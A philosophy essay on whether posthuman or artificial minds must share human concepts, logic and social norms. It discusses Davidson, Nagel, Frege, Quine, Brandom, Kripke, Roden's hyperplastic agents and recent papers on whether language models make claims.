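That leaves languages we can translate only in part. If strangers reject a sentence that we translate as something obvious, we can say either that they have a different belief or that we have misread one of their concepts, and no general principle settles which. Davidson concludes that we could never judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. He adds that we cannot say all speakers share one scheme either, because if it makes no sense to call schemes different, it makes no sense to call them the same. So even if his argument succeeds, it does not quite establish the bounded posthumanists' claim that posthumans would share our concepts.

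The step from Tarski is doubtful. We can use his requirement to check a theory of truth stated in our own language, but people often apply the idea of truth to claims they cannot restate. A patient may believe that what her doctors are saying to each other is true without understanding any of it. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* suggests a more general criticism, that Davidson confuses having reason to believe that a community speaks a language with its actually speaking one.

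Davidson thinks speakers must be interpretable because language is by nature a means of communication, so its meanings have to be publicly available. Ludwig grants this, but says it implies only that a speaker could be interpreted by someone with mostly true beliefs, beliefs about the surroundings similar to the speaker's, and a language of largely overlapping expressive power. He says Davidson needs the much stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret any other in any circumstances. Plutonians who understood each other perfectly would meet the weaker condition even if we could never understand them.

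### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), treats Davidson as a kind of idealist who thinks nothing can exist beyond what we could conceive. Nagel finds this view "crazily self-important", given how small a part of the universe we are. He asks us to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine. They could never understand some truths, such as those of advanced physics, and there might be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds theirs. Nagel also imagines a world where everyone has these limits, and a philosopher there wonders whether some facts are beyond the understanding of anyone like him. There would be such facts, and it is hard to believe that his question makes no sense.

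Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, thinks Nagel's reply is incomplete. Nagel explains why Davidson's conclusion is counterintuitive but does not say what is wrong with Davidson's argument for it. Edward compares this to rejecting determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will.

That criticism is fair to Nagel's case as a whole, but his example still counts against inferring "it is not a language" from "we could not translate it". A lecture on general relativity is still speech even if everyone in the audience has a mental age of nine. Davidson could answer that these listeners understand most of what physicists say about everyday matters such as food, weather and children, so their failure is only partial. That reply would show that the example does not support the possibility of a wholly untranslatable language, but the example does make it plausible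 that an advanced mind could share our everyday talk and also have a large body of thought that we could never translate.

Edward adds a case in which someone has all the concepts needed to understand a truth but still cannot understand it. A child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player has resigned, and learns that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain how, using only concepts the child has, such as king and move, but the child cannot follow and never will. So we might be unable to understand some truths even if our language could express them all. Edward concludes that Davidson need not be an idealist. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* defends Davidson in the same way, on the ground that he limits which truths can be stated, not what exists.

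### Whether thought needs language

So far the argument has been about speakers. Posthumans who had given up language could escape it completely, unless creatures without language have no beliefs. In "Thought and Talk" and *Rational Animals*, Davidson argues that they have none:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.
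4. So a creature with any propositional attitude has a language.

Davidson introduces his argument with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether it also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree. A person could believe one and not the other, but nothing the dog does seems to settle which it believes. Davidson admits that such cases suggest only that there cannot be much thought without language.

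Davidson supports line 2 by appealing to surprise. If someone believes she has a coin in her pocket and then finds the pocket empty, she is surprised only if she notices that her belief was false, which means having a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that nothing could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this. He supports line 3 by arguing that the contrast between true and false belief gets its use from interpreting other people's speech, where we have to allow for a difference between what a speaker takes to be true and what is true.

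Both lines face serious objections. Ludwig cites psychologists who have argued that young children, after they begin to talk, for a time cannot recognise that they once had a false belief. These children speak and think but, on Davidson's account, could not be surprised. An omniscient being would have beliefs, but it could not be surprised either. Ludwig is willing to accept line 2 for a different reason, that having beliefs involves having the concept of action, which involves the concept of belief. But he sees no reason why only speech should give a creature a use for the concept of error. A creature could also use it to correct its own past beliefs, or to explain why a dog is barking at the wrong tree.

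Adina Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that "concept of belief" has several meanings, and that Davidson's premises are all true only if the meaning changes partway through his argument, which makes it invalid. Some interpreters think Davidson meant only that we could never confirm that a speechless creature was thinking. That claim is easier to defend, but it puts no limit on what such a creature could be.

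Ludwig also has a good answer to the puzzle about the oak. We can describe the dog's state with a group of sentences that explain its behaviour equally well, just as we can give one temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The group includes "the cat went up that oak" but not "the cat has turned into an acorn". He mentions the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's story of a hunting dog that comes to three roads, sniffs two of them and sets off down the third without sniffing. The dog behaves as if it had reasoned that the prey took one of the three roads, but not the first or second. A simpler mechanism might produce the same behaviour, but if the dog does reason like this, it obeys a logical norm that it has no words for.

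Davidson expects people to accuse him of anthropocentrism for making thought depend on language. He says the complaint is just but should not be aimed at him, since he merely describes "a feature of certain concepts". This concedes a lot to Roden, because if the word "belief" is tailored to human speakers, a posthuman without language might have no beliefs but have some other kind of state that guided it through the world just as well.

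### Frege's madness and Wittgenstein's wood sellers

The claim about coherence is better supported than the claim about language, and the obvious way to test it is to imagine a mind with a different logic. Frege did so in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), while attacking the view that the laws of logic are generalisations about how people think. If we met beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours, he wrote, a logician who held that view could only report that those laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege would call it a hitherto unknown kind of madness. Because he took logic to be about truth, he thought that one side had to be wrong, and he was sure it was theirs.

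The beings Frege imagines do make judgements, even if they make them badly. He says that although we cannot reject a basic law of logic ourselves, we can suppose that other beings reject it, just not that they are right to. So, for Frege, every thinker ought to follow the laws of logic, but a being that breaks them can still be a thinker.

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein describes people who price wood by the area of ground the pile covers, ignoring its height. A stack of twelve planks covering one square metre would cost twelve times as much if the planks were laid side by side. If we spread out a small pile to show these people that the amount of wood has not changed, they may answer that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. Wittgenstein says we would then presumably conclude that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and that they have a different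 system of payment.

The philosopher Barry Stroud asked what else these people would have to believe. Would they say, for example, that a man could pick up as much wood as he could lift, drop it so that it scattered, and discover that he had been carrying more than he could lift? If they would, we can no longer tell what they mean by "more" and "lift". If they wouldn't, they presumably understand weight and volume as we do and charge for something else, perhaps the use of the ground. Either way, we have not found people who reason intelligibly about quantity by rules that contradict ours.

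### Changing the subject

W. V. Quine, from whom Davidson took the principle of charity, generalised this claim. If someone applied all our rules for "and" to the word "or", and vice versa, we would say that he had swapped the words rather than adopted a new logic. Quine treats the denial of basic logical laws in the same way. If someone accepts some sentences of the form "p and not p", his "not" is no longer recognisable as negation, and when he tries to deny the old doctrine "he only changes the subject".

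Davidson's radical interpreter begins by looking for the best way to fit our own logic onto the stranger's language. That is a sensible way to begin, but it weakens the results as evidence about minds in general. If interpreters treat every apparent breach of our logic as a sign of bad translation, they will not find an alien logic even if there is one.

Quine's claim also fits awkwardly with disputes among human logicians. Classical logicians accept that a run of a thousand consecutive sevens either occurs somewhere in the decimal expansion of pi or does not. Intuitionists, who tie mathematical truth to proof, will not assert this until someone has a method for settling it. The two sides agree about most inferences, give each other reasons, and seem to disagree about more than words. If they only meant different things by "or" and "not", each could add the other's words to their own vocabulary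 and stop arguing.

Graham Priest goes further and holds that some contradictions are true. His standard example is the sentence "this sentence is false", which he takes to be both true and false. In his best-known logic, LP, even the traveller's three beliefs could all be true, provided that "if p then q" means only "either not p or q". Suppose that p ("today is Sunday") is both true and false, and that q ("the last train leaves at nine") is simply false. Then p is true, "either not p or q" is true because "not p" is, and "not q" is true because q is false. So not every proposed logic includes the norm that forbids her beliefs.

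This gives her little help, though. Priest thinks true contradictions occur in special cases, such as sentences about their own truth, so he would still tell her to check a calendar. He also uses a stronger conditional, for which p and "if p then q" do guarantee q.

### Having no logic

A reasoner who uses a non-classical logic still has a logic. An intuitionist can misapply intuitionist rules, and Priest can accept a contradiction without being committed to every other claim, because his logic blocks that inference. For both of them, accepting one claim can still support some claims and rule out others.

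A mind with no logic would give an interpreter nothing to work with, because no belief she attributed to it would make any difference to what else it believed or did. Aristotle discussed a man who says that everything is equally so and not so. He asked why this man walks to Megara when he thinks he should go there, instead of staying at home, and why he does not walk into a well. The man's behaviour shows that he does not really think falling in is just as good as not falling in. Aristotle said that if the man truly made no such distinctions, he would be no better than a plant.

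Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) helps to explain what is missing in someone who accepts an argument's premises but doesn't draw its conclusion. In an adapted version of Carroll's example, the tortoise accepts that today is Sunday and that if today is Sunday, the last train leaves at nine, but it does not accept that the last train leaves at nine. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the last train leaves at nine. The tortoise accepts this too and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds another conditional covering all three premises, and so on without end.

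The usual lesson is that a rule of inference cannot be just one more premise. Having a logic means being disposed to move from some thoughts to others, and a creature could assent to every law of logic without being able to do that. Unlike the traveller, the tortoise never contradicts itself, because it does not deny the conclusion. But if it never drew a conclusion from any conditional, we would have no reason to think it meant "if" by "if".

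Ludwig makes a similar point against Stephen Stich. Drawing on Christopher Cherniak's work on minimal rationality, Stich imagines people who find our easy inferences hard and our hard ones easy. Ludwig replies that the hard inferences involve the same concepts as the easy ones. If someone could prove what looked like difficult theorems about conjunction but could not see that "p and q" implies p, we would have little reason to say that the theorems were about conjunction.

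Charity requires that some of a believer's beliefs support or rule out others, but it does not require classical logic or any particular inference. This limits posthuman believers, though much less than Davidson's phrase "a largely correct logic" suggests.

### Whether logically alien thought is thought

In "The Search for Logically Alien Thought" (1991), James Conant questions whether we understand what we are looking for when we search for a logically alien mind. He follows the idea from Descartes, who held that God could have made contradictions true, through Kant and Frege to Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. He finds Frege's position unstable. To say that logical aliens contradict us, we must recognise one of their judgements as the denial of one of ours, but that gives it a place in our logic, so it is not alien. If we cannot give it a place, we have no reason to say that they disagree with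 us, or that they are judging anything.

On his reading of Wittgenstein, Conant thinks we have given the phrase "logically alien thought" no sense and only have the illusion of understanding it. He therefore objects even to the claim that such thought is impossible, because that claim treats the phrase as describing something definite that no mind can do.

Conant's argument works against Frege's beings but not against the Plutonians. Contradiction is a relation between two judgements, so anyone who says that the aliens' judgement contradicts ours claims to know how the two are logically related. We make no such claim about a language that we merely happen to be unable to understand. Conant therefore does not repeat Davidson's mistake of inferring that something makes no sense from the fact that we cannot make sense of it.

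If Conant is right, bounded posthumanists have not discovered a fact about posthumans when they say that none will think illogically, and Roden cannot offer illogical thinkers as a possibility they overlook. Roden's better examples are beings that make no judgements at all. Neither charity nor Conant's argument gives us a reason to think that such beings could not act effectively.

### Proofs by machines

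AI systems now provide some evidence about shared logical standards. In an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so they met a standard that human mathematicians also accept. But Lean checks only the finished proof. It would accept the same proof from a system that reasoned much as a mathematician does and from one that generated millions of candidates by a process with no human counterpart and discarded the failures.

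## Whether reasoning requires a community with shared rules

People wrote the rules that Lean checks proofs against, and people treat a proof that fails the check as a mistake. Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks all reasoning depends on being treated as right or mistaken in this way. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that creatures have beliefs and intentions of their own only if they belong to a community whose members hold one another to shared standards. If he is right, posthumans could not think without a language and some sort of society.

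### Why Brandom thinks thought is social

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. A traveller's belief about the last train has it, and so does a printed timetable, but the timetable is about trains only because people read it that way. Brandom calls intentionality derived if it depends on an outside interpreter, and original if it does not.

According to Roden, Brandom accepts Dennett's idea that we ascribe beliefs to things to make sense of what they do, but finds it incomplete. Someone who ascribes beliefs to a frog must have beliefs herself, and Dennett does not say what qualifies her as an interpreter. If she has beliefs only because a second person interprets her, and he has them only because a third interprets him, and so on, nobody's beliefs ever acquire content. Brandom's solution is a community whose members interpret one another.

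Brandom argues that using a concept takes more than reacting reliably. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things as accurately as any human. But a human who says "this is red" also treats it as a reason to say "this is coloured" and as a reason not to say "this is green". Brandom calls this ability to give, assess and answer to reasons "sapience". The parrot has only sentience, and any concept of red we find in its squawk is one we have attributed to it.

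On this account, to be sapient is to play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the basic move is an assertion. He takes from Wilfrid Sellars the idea that rules govern how a player enters the game, moves within it and leaves it. Seeing something red entitles her to enter by saying "this is red", which then entitles her to say "this is coloured". A statement such as "I shall leave at half past eight" takes her out of the game because it requires her to act.

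A speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it, and others may ask what entitles her to it. Suppose the traveller says that today is Sunday and that if today is Sunday, the last train leaves at nine. Her friends will count her as committed to the last train's leaving at nine, even if she has not noticed that this follows. If she then denies it, her commitments conflict and she cannot be entitled to all of them. Her friends can refuse to rely on what she says about trains until she takes something back. Consistency is therefore a norm about what she may claim in front of others, and it applies to her regardless of what she is thinking.

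Brandom calls keeping track of these commitments and entitlements scorekeeping. Different people can keep different scores for the same speaker. In Roden's example, an onlooker sees a masked figure climbing a skyscraper and says that Spiderman is climbing it. She does not know that Spiderman is Peter Parker, so by her own score she is not entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing it. A friend who knows his identity will count her as committed to that claim. The rules of English allow anyone to replace one name with the other once she learns that they name the same man, but what a sentence implies for her depends on what else she accepts. So members of a community can share rules without drawing all the same inferences.

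### Which posthumans this would rule out

In *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*, Frápolli and Wischin (2019) asked Brandom whether the boundary of sapience might be fuzzy, and he answered that it is "a sharp, bright line". He allows that some apes follow social norms and treat one another's behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate. But he sees no evidence that they keep separate track of what an ape is committed to and what it is entitled to, or that they pass entitlements on by inference and testimony, as people do when they repeat what a reliable friend told them. He also thinks that every other use of language depends on assertion, and that someone who cannot say that the door is shut cannot order anyone to shut it.

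This standard is demanding, but it does not require a human or even a living body. Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that he sees no reason in principle why computers could not meet it, and he rejects John Searle's view that artificial intelligence requires sentience. He distinguishes a computer that joins our practice, using words we have already given meaning, from a group of computers that give their messages meaning through their own exchanges, without our help. He considers the second much harder to achieve. Robots that had left the Wide Human could presumably keep using a human language or found a practice of their own.

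In that 2018 conversation, Brandom thought the biggest technical obstacle was that new information can spoil a good inference. The traveller may reasonably infer from the timetable that the last train leaves at nine, until she hears about engineering works. She cannot check in advance for every strike, flood and fallen tree, so she has to ignore such possibilities until one becomes relevant. Language models now handle ordinary examples like this, and the current dispute is mostly about whether they have any standing in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

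Roden concludes that if Brandom is right, posthumans with concepts and intentions would be "subjects of discourse" who assess one another by public rules. They would also need a language with parts such as names and predicates. Like Wennemann's account of persons, Brandom's theory is compatible with the existence of solitary machines that have no language. Brandom would have to say that such a machine intends things only in the sense in which a frog or a maze-running robot does. That would be a strange description of a machine that had outwitted everyone on Earth, so his theory needs strong support.

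### Plus, quus and mistakes

Roden looks for that support in Brandom's account of where the rules come from. Not all of them can be explicit instructions. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, gives the example of a rule for applying the word "green", which someone could take to mean that "green" is correct for green things until tomorrow and for blue things after that. A further rule might forbid this reading, but she could misread that one too, and so on without end. Brandom concludes that explicit rules must rest on norms that people follow in practice without stating them. He then has to explain what makes a practice follow one norm and not another.

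It cannot simply be the pattern in what people have done, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits endlessly many patterns. Saul Kripke's well-known example, which he drew from his reading of Wittgenstein, concerns someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far fits both addition and quus. For 20 and 30, both give 50. But for 57 and 68, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If she answers 125, we can rule out quus, but not a similar function that gives 5 whenever either number is 69 or more. Each new answer rules out some functions and leaves infinitely many others. If she answers 5, we cannot tell from her record alone that she has made a mistake, because she may be following quus correctly.

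Brandom rejects the natural proposal that the rule she is following depends on what she is disposed to answer, including for sums she will never do. If it did, she could not go wrong as long as she did what she was disposed to do. She is surely disposed to answer 125, but suppose that when she is tired she forgets to carry, and so is disposed to answer 115. Then 115 would be the right answer by her rule, but we want to be able to say that she is adding and doing it badly.

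Hattiangadi thinks he dismisses dispositions too quickly, and Roden mentions a better version of the idea from C. B. Martin and John Heil. Something can interfere with a disposition without removing it, as when packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Tiredness might likewise block the woman's disposition to add, which would allow her to make mistakes. But it is hard to say why the tiredness is the interference and the addition is the real disposition, when a perverse observer could describe her the other way round. Any answer must avoid assuming that she ought to be adding.

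Brandom also refuses to treat norms as facts that exist independently of us, since it would then be a mystery how evolved animals came to detect them. He says that we institute norms by treating one another's actions as correct or incorrect. In his example, a ticket-taker who accepts a ticket and lets its holder in treats her as entitled to enter, and this treatment makes her entitled. Among creatures without language, treating an action as incorrect might just mean hitting whoever did it with a stick. This seems to explain how a creature can make a mistake, because it can be disposed to do things that the others punish.

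### What the ticket-taker is enforcing

Hattiangadi objects that punishing and permitting are also behaviour, and so fit as many rules as adding does. Roden applies her objection to the ticket-taker. Suppose he has no language and has opened the door to everyone who has shown him a ticket. He may be admitting people because they have tickets. He may instead be enforcing a rule that admits only ticket holders born within five miles, if nobody born further away has come yet. Or the rule may bar everybody, and he has been misapplying it. His behaviour fits all three descriptions, and adding facts about his dispositions would not rule any of them out.

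In Hattiangadi's own example, two creatures, John and Emma, can make sounds but do not yet have concepts. John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma later punishes him. By calling it red, he might have committed himself to saying that it is not blue, or that it is not "grue", a philosophers' term for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Nothing in Emma's behaviour settles which commitment she is enforcing. The thought "he broke the rule about blue" would settle it, but Brandom cannot assume that she has thoughts with definite content, because he uses punishments like hers to explain how creatures come to have such thoughts. If he did assume it, he would also have to say what makes her understanding of the rule correct, which brings back the endless series of rules.

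Brandom might reply that a practice follows a norm if an ideal interpreter, who knew everything about how its participants behave, would say that it does. Such an interpreter would surely describe the ticket-taker as checking tickets. Anthropologists work this way, and Hattiangadi accepts that they must bring their own standards to an unfamiliar community. But Brandom uses his creatures without language to help explain how interpreters came to exist. If the creatures' behaviour follows norms only because someone like us would describe it that way, he has explained the simple practice by the sophisticated one, when he needed to do the reverse.

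Roden adds that Brandom's complaint against Dennett now applies to Brandom's own theory. The theory depends on an interpreter, but nobody has said what makes something an interpreter. The interpreters we know are human, speak languages and find addition more natural than quus. If "ideal interpreter" means an improved version of them, the theory describes which minds humans would recognise. If it means any possible interpreter, we can't use the theory to set limits on posthumans until we know what all possible interpreters have in common, which is what we hoped to learn from the theory.

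Roden finds the same gap in Joseph Heath's proposal, which derives norms from two individuals who each expect certain responses from the other and whose behaviour settles over time into a single pattern. Two pendulum clocks on the same wall can also settle into a single pattern, but we do not say they have agreed on a norm. Heath's individuals presumably differ from the clocks because they expect things of each other, but expecting is already a mental state with content.

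Roden concludes that we have no reason to think posthumans must belong to a community whose members give reasons, although it may still turn out that they must. We do interpret and assess one another, but we know little about what these practices consist in, so we cannot tell which of their features every mind would have to share. His point is "not that interpretationism is false but that it is unilluminating". He does not conclude that thought could exist without social practices, or that Brandom is wrong about human beings. Roden's argument supports this modest conclusion well.

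### Replies on Brandom's behalf

In *Implicit Norms*, Pietro Salis (2019) thinks Hattiangadi's objection rests on a demand that Brandom need not meet. He follows Heath in distinguishing sanctions that we can describe without mentioning norms, such as a beating, from sanctions that are themselves changes in someone's standing. For example, a community might punish an offender by taking away her right to attend the weekly festival, and nobody can describe this punishment without using the idea of a right. Salis argues that a whole system could use only sanctions of the second kind, so that there are "norms all the way down" and no need for a foundation in mere behaviour. He adds that the question of whether a person broke one rule or another is misplaced when asked from outside, because those who take part in the practice already know.

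Salis's view of norms is reasonable. Most people who trust arithmetic have never seen anyone reduce it to something else, and they are not wrong to trust it. Hattiangadi replies that Brandom set out to solve the problem about rules and cannot now decline to solve it without giving a reason, but a philosopher who had not set out to solve it could accept Salis's view. The view is of little use for predicting posthumans, however. We are not members of any posthuman practice, so if only members can tell which norms a practice follows, we could watch posthumans for years without learning what their norms were, and we would still need an argument that they must have any.

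*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog essay responding to Roden, suggests that norms do not have to be perfectly definite. If the ticket-taker lets in a ticket holder from fifty miles away, the rule about birthplace becomes less plausible. If the crowd complains when he turns someone away, many other rules become less plausible too. Infinitely many rules remain, but perhaps few enough sensible ones for us to talk about what he is enforcing. The essay compares this with how judges apply old law to new cases. Earlier judgments limit a judge's decision without fully determining it, and her decision makes the law a little more definite for later judges.

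That picture of human norms is more believable than one in which Emma's stick must settle everything at once, but it fits badly with Brandom's sharp line between sapient creatures and others. If norms can be more or less definite, it is hard to see why creatures could not be more or less sapient, with apes and some machines somewhere in the middle. And if norms need only be definite enough, a solitary creature's habits of correcting itself might qualify.

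Another defence is that a practice can be necessary for thought even if nobody can explain how it began or what it consists in. People knew they needed air long before anyone knew about oxygen. But they knew this from seeing people and animals die without it, and nobody has seen what happens to a wide range of minds without a community. Brandom relies instead on his argument that not all intentionality can be derived. Even if that argument is sound, it implies only that some thinkers do not owe their thoughts to an outside interpreter, and such a thinker could be alone.

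To show that a solitary machine could not reason, Brandom needs Wittgenstein's point that someone can think she is following a rule when she is not. The worry is that if nobody else can correct her, whatever seems right to her will be right. But a solitary machine could repeat a calculation, notice that the answers differ, find a fault in its memory and throw out the earlier answer, thereby treating its own past work as mistaken. A sceptic can reply that nothing in this behaviour determines whether the machine is following the rule for plus or for quus, but, as Hattiangadi has argued, the sceptic has an equally good case against a community. Simon Blackburn's "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984) similarly argues that a group has no means of fixing a rule beyond those available to an individual over time. Unless Brandom's defenders can find some, the problem about rules gives us no reason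 to think that reasoning requires a community.

The last reply is that Roden himself seems to rely on the practice whose importance he questions. He gives reasons for his view, expects readers to follow them, and would presumably withdraw a claim if someone refuted it. Roden (2019), in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, reports a similar argument from Ray Brassier that we cannot stop thinking of ourselves as rational agents even when we use science to correct our picture of ourselves, because correcting a picture is something rational agents do. Roden can accept this about himself, his readers and every scientist, but like Ratcliffe's condition on inquirers, it does not extend to posthumans who never argue about anything.

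Roden uses music to suggest what skilled action without norms could be like. Composition students learn a rule, dating from the Renaissance composer Palestrina, that a melody should follow a large leap with a step in the opposite direction. The music researcher David Huron reports that composers break this rule about as often as they deliberately follow it. Melodies tend to turn back after leaps that land near the top or bottom of their range, but only because most of the remaining notes lie in that direction. Listeners still expect the step back, and they are right about 70 per cent of the time. Roden infers that the supposed rule describes what listeners expect, and that improvising musicians work with such expectations without obeying any norm. The example makes his view easier to imagine but is weak evidence for it, because jazz musicians learn a shared language long before they learn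 to improvise.

### Whether language models make claims

Several recent papers deny that language models are players of Brandom's game, even though models can state a claim, defend it and withdraw it when a user objects. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that only the people keep score in conversations between people and models. They decide whether an answer is correct, and they bear the responsibility for acting on it. For Fenoglio, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, so no test of ability could show that a model does it. He leaves open whether future institutions could put artificial systems in that position. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates taking part in norms from being something that people use within them, but unlike Brandom, it makes experience a condition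 of taking part.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, concludes that models only simulate assertion. He argues that children learn to speak among people who hold them responsible for what they say, while models learn which words tend to follow which. He says this is still true after further training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust it to produce more of the kind rated highly. But this training looks a lot like what Emma does to John. If her punishments can create a norm, Sambrotta needs to explain why the ratings cannot. If her punishments cannot create one, he has the same difficulty with children. He could answer that a child comes to correct others and accept blame, while a model has no reputation of its own to lose. That difference is real, but it is a difference in social position, which people could change without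 altering the model.

Evidence from what models write is thin and hard to interpret. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies Brandom's standard to a single short answer in which the model Claude Sonnet considers whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad asks whether a model that explains itself is really taking part in the game of giving and asking for reasons or only producing "reason-shaped prose". One answer is little evidence about models in general, and on Fenoglio's view even a thousand perfect ones would not settle the matter. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about what models can do to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and thought, which seems right here. If sapience is a position that a community grants, current models mostly lack it because people have not granted it,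 and we can infer little from that about how they reason.

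## Agents that can rewrite any part of themselves

Davidson's linguist and Brandom's scorekeepers both need a mind that stays much the same while they study it. The linguist compares what a stranger says today with what he said last week, and the scorekeepers hold a speaker to her earlier claims. A hyperplastic agent need not stay the same. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden argues that if Davidson is right about how minds relate to bodies, nobody could interpret this agent as having beliefs and desires, and the agent would have no use for those concepts either. A norm against contradictory beliefs would then not help us explain how it works or predict what it will do.

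A hyperplastic agent can alter any part of itself, however finely, without losing its agency or its capacity to make more changes. Suppose it has unpleasant memories associated with the taste of milk. A human might need hours of cognitive behavioural therapy to get rid of them. The agent could find the pathways involved and rewire them so that remembering milk no longer triggers the unpleasant memories. It could alter anything else it knows or values in the same way. Such an agent need not have a biological brain. Roden took the idea of hyperplastic agents from Steve Omohundro's speculations about the goals of intelligent robots.

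### Anomalous monism

Roden's main premise comes from anomalous monism, Davidson's theory of how thoughts fit into the physical world. The theory covers propositional attitudes but not sensations such as pains and tickles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* sets out the three principles behind it. The first is that some mental events cause physical events or result from them, as when rain makes someone believe that it is raining. The second is that whenever one event causes another, the two are covered by a strict law, which is a law that accounts for everything that could interfere. The third is that no strict law can predict or explain a mental event.

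These principles seem to conflict. If rain causes a belief, a strict law must cover the two events, yet no strict law can be stated in terms of beliefs. Davidson's solution is that laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. If the explosion that destroyed a bridge was also the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event destroyed the bridge, but no law of physics is stated in terms of newsworthiness. Similarly, the event we describe as someone's coming to believe that it is raining must have another description that does appear in a strict law, and Davidson thought only physics could provide one. He concluded that every mental event that interacts with the physical world is itself a physical event, although no strict law connects its mental and physical descriptions.

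Davidson's reasons for denying such laws rest on the principle of charity. An interpreter attributes beliefs to a person that make sense of her speech and actions as a whole, and may have to revise them on learning more. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a pattern in the traveller's brain whenever her friends would say she believes that today is Sunday. She later explains that she knew it was Monday, but that it was a public holiday and the trains were running on a Sunday timetable. Her friends change their minds about what she believed, although the record of her brain has not changed. He thought physical theory had nothing corresponding to this demand that a person's attitudes make sense together, so no discovery about the brain could put an attribution of belief beyond revision.

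However, he held that mental properties supervene on physical ones, meaning that two events with all the same physical properties also have all the same mental properties.

### From no laws to no interpretation

Roden's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. No strict laws connect an agent's physical states with its beliefs and desires.
2. Rough generalisations from past alterations are no substitute, because a hyperplastic agent may change so much that they stop holding.
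3. So it cannot reliably infer what it will believe or want after altering itself.
4. It also cannot assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, because some later alteration might remove the belief anyway.
5. So the concepts of belief and desire do not help it to predict itself or others of its kind.
6. They would not help humans to predict it either, so we could not interpret it by Davidson's method, which works by attributing beliefs and desires.

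Roden calls the result the "instrumental elimination" of folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. He claims only that hyperplastic agents would stop using it because it would not work for them, just as an accurate street map would stop working in a town whose builders moved the streets every night. He does not claim that folk psychology is false, as some philosophers who want to eliminate it do.

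A reductionist, who thinks that science can explain beliefs in physical terms, can reject line 1. Roden leaves this reply open and assumes that some version of Davidson's view is right. That is a reasonable way to argue against Davidson, and it also works against Brandom, since Roden says that a similar argument follows if the space of reasons depends on norms that can't be reduced to regularities in behaviour. Many philosophers who think that reason sets limits on all minds are themselves committed to something like line 1.

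Line 1 is insecure as a claim about real minds, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several arguments for it and finds a gap in each. One argument is that a belief explains an action only in combination with other attitudes, which depend on others in turn, without end. But Davidson acknowledged that all systems of measurement are holistic in this way. William Child argues that generalisations about people depend on too much context to become strict laws. The same seems true of the generalisation that matches light when struck, yet Davidson thinks strict laws underlie it. These objections do not prove that strict laws about beliefs exist. But if such laws existed and a hyperplastic agent knew them, it could calculate what it would believe after any change to itself, and folk psychology would be more useful to it than it is to us.

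### Prediction without strict laws

Even if line 1 is true, line 3 needs more support. Roden says that the agent's inability to predict its future psychology "follows simply because there are no psychophysical laws". But Davidson ruled out only strict laws. He accepted generalisations that hold other things being equal, such as that people who come to believe they are pregnant stop smoking. Doctors and engineers routinely rely on hedged generalisations. In his 2018 paper, Roden describes as "modest" his assumption that mental life is neither reducible to the body's physical state nor inferable from it, but ruling out every such inference goes well beyond Davidson.

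The milk example depends on such an inference. The agent must know which pathways carry the unpleasant memories and that rewiring them will stop those memories from returning. Roden could reply that an unpleasant association is more like a tickle than a belief, and so falls outside anomalous monism. But he also says that the agent could alter any other "informational or value-relevant state" the same way, and that must include beliefs.

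Supervenience also lets the agent learn by trial and error, which requires no strict laws. The agent could record its physical state, make an alteration, see how it then spoke and acted, and restore the earlier state if it disliked the result. Restoring its physical state should also restore its old beliefs, at least as far as they depend only on what is inside it. The altered agent might not want to change back, but the original could avoid that problem by trying the alteration on a copy.

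The argument depends mainly on line 2. Roden accepts that rough generalisations may be reliable for "merely plastic" creatures like us, whose basic design stays fairly constant, but he calls the hyperplastic agent "protean". His definition doesn't justify that description, because it requires only that the agent be able to change any part of itself, not that it actually do so. A homeowner who could knock down any wall in her house can still predict where her kitchen will be tomorrow. Similarly, a hyperplastic agent that plans to edit only its memories of milk has good reason to expect that it will still believe that Lima is the capital of Peru.

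Roden could reply that a physical state may not remain the same belief just because the agent leaves it alone. On Davidson's view, the content of a belief depends on how it fits with the agent's other beliefs. If the agent deleted everything else it knew about cities and countries, the state it had left alone would no longer be a belief about Lima. This is the best defence of line 2, but it works only for large changes. People learn and forget things continually, and we can still predict that most will know the capital of their own country next year.

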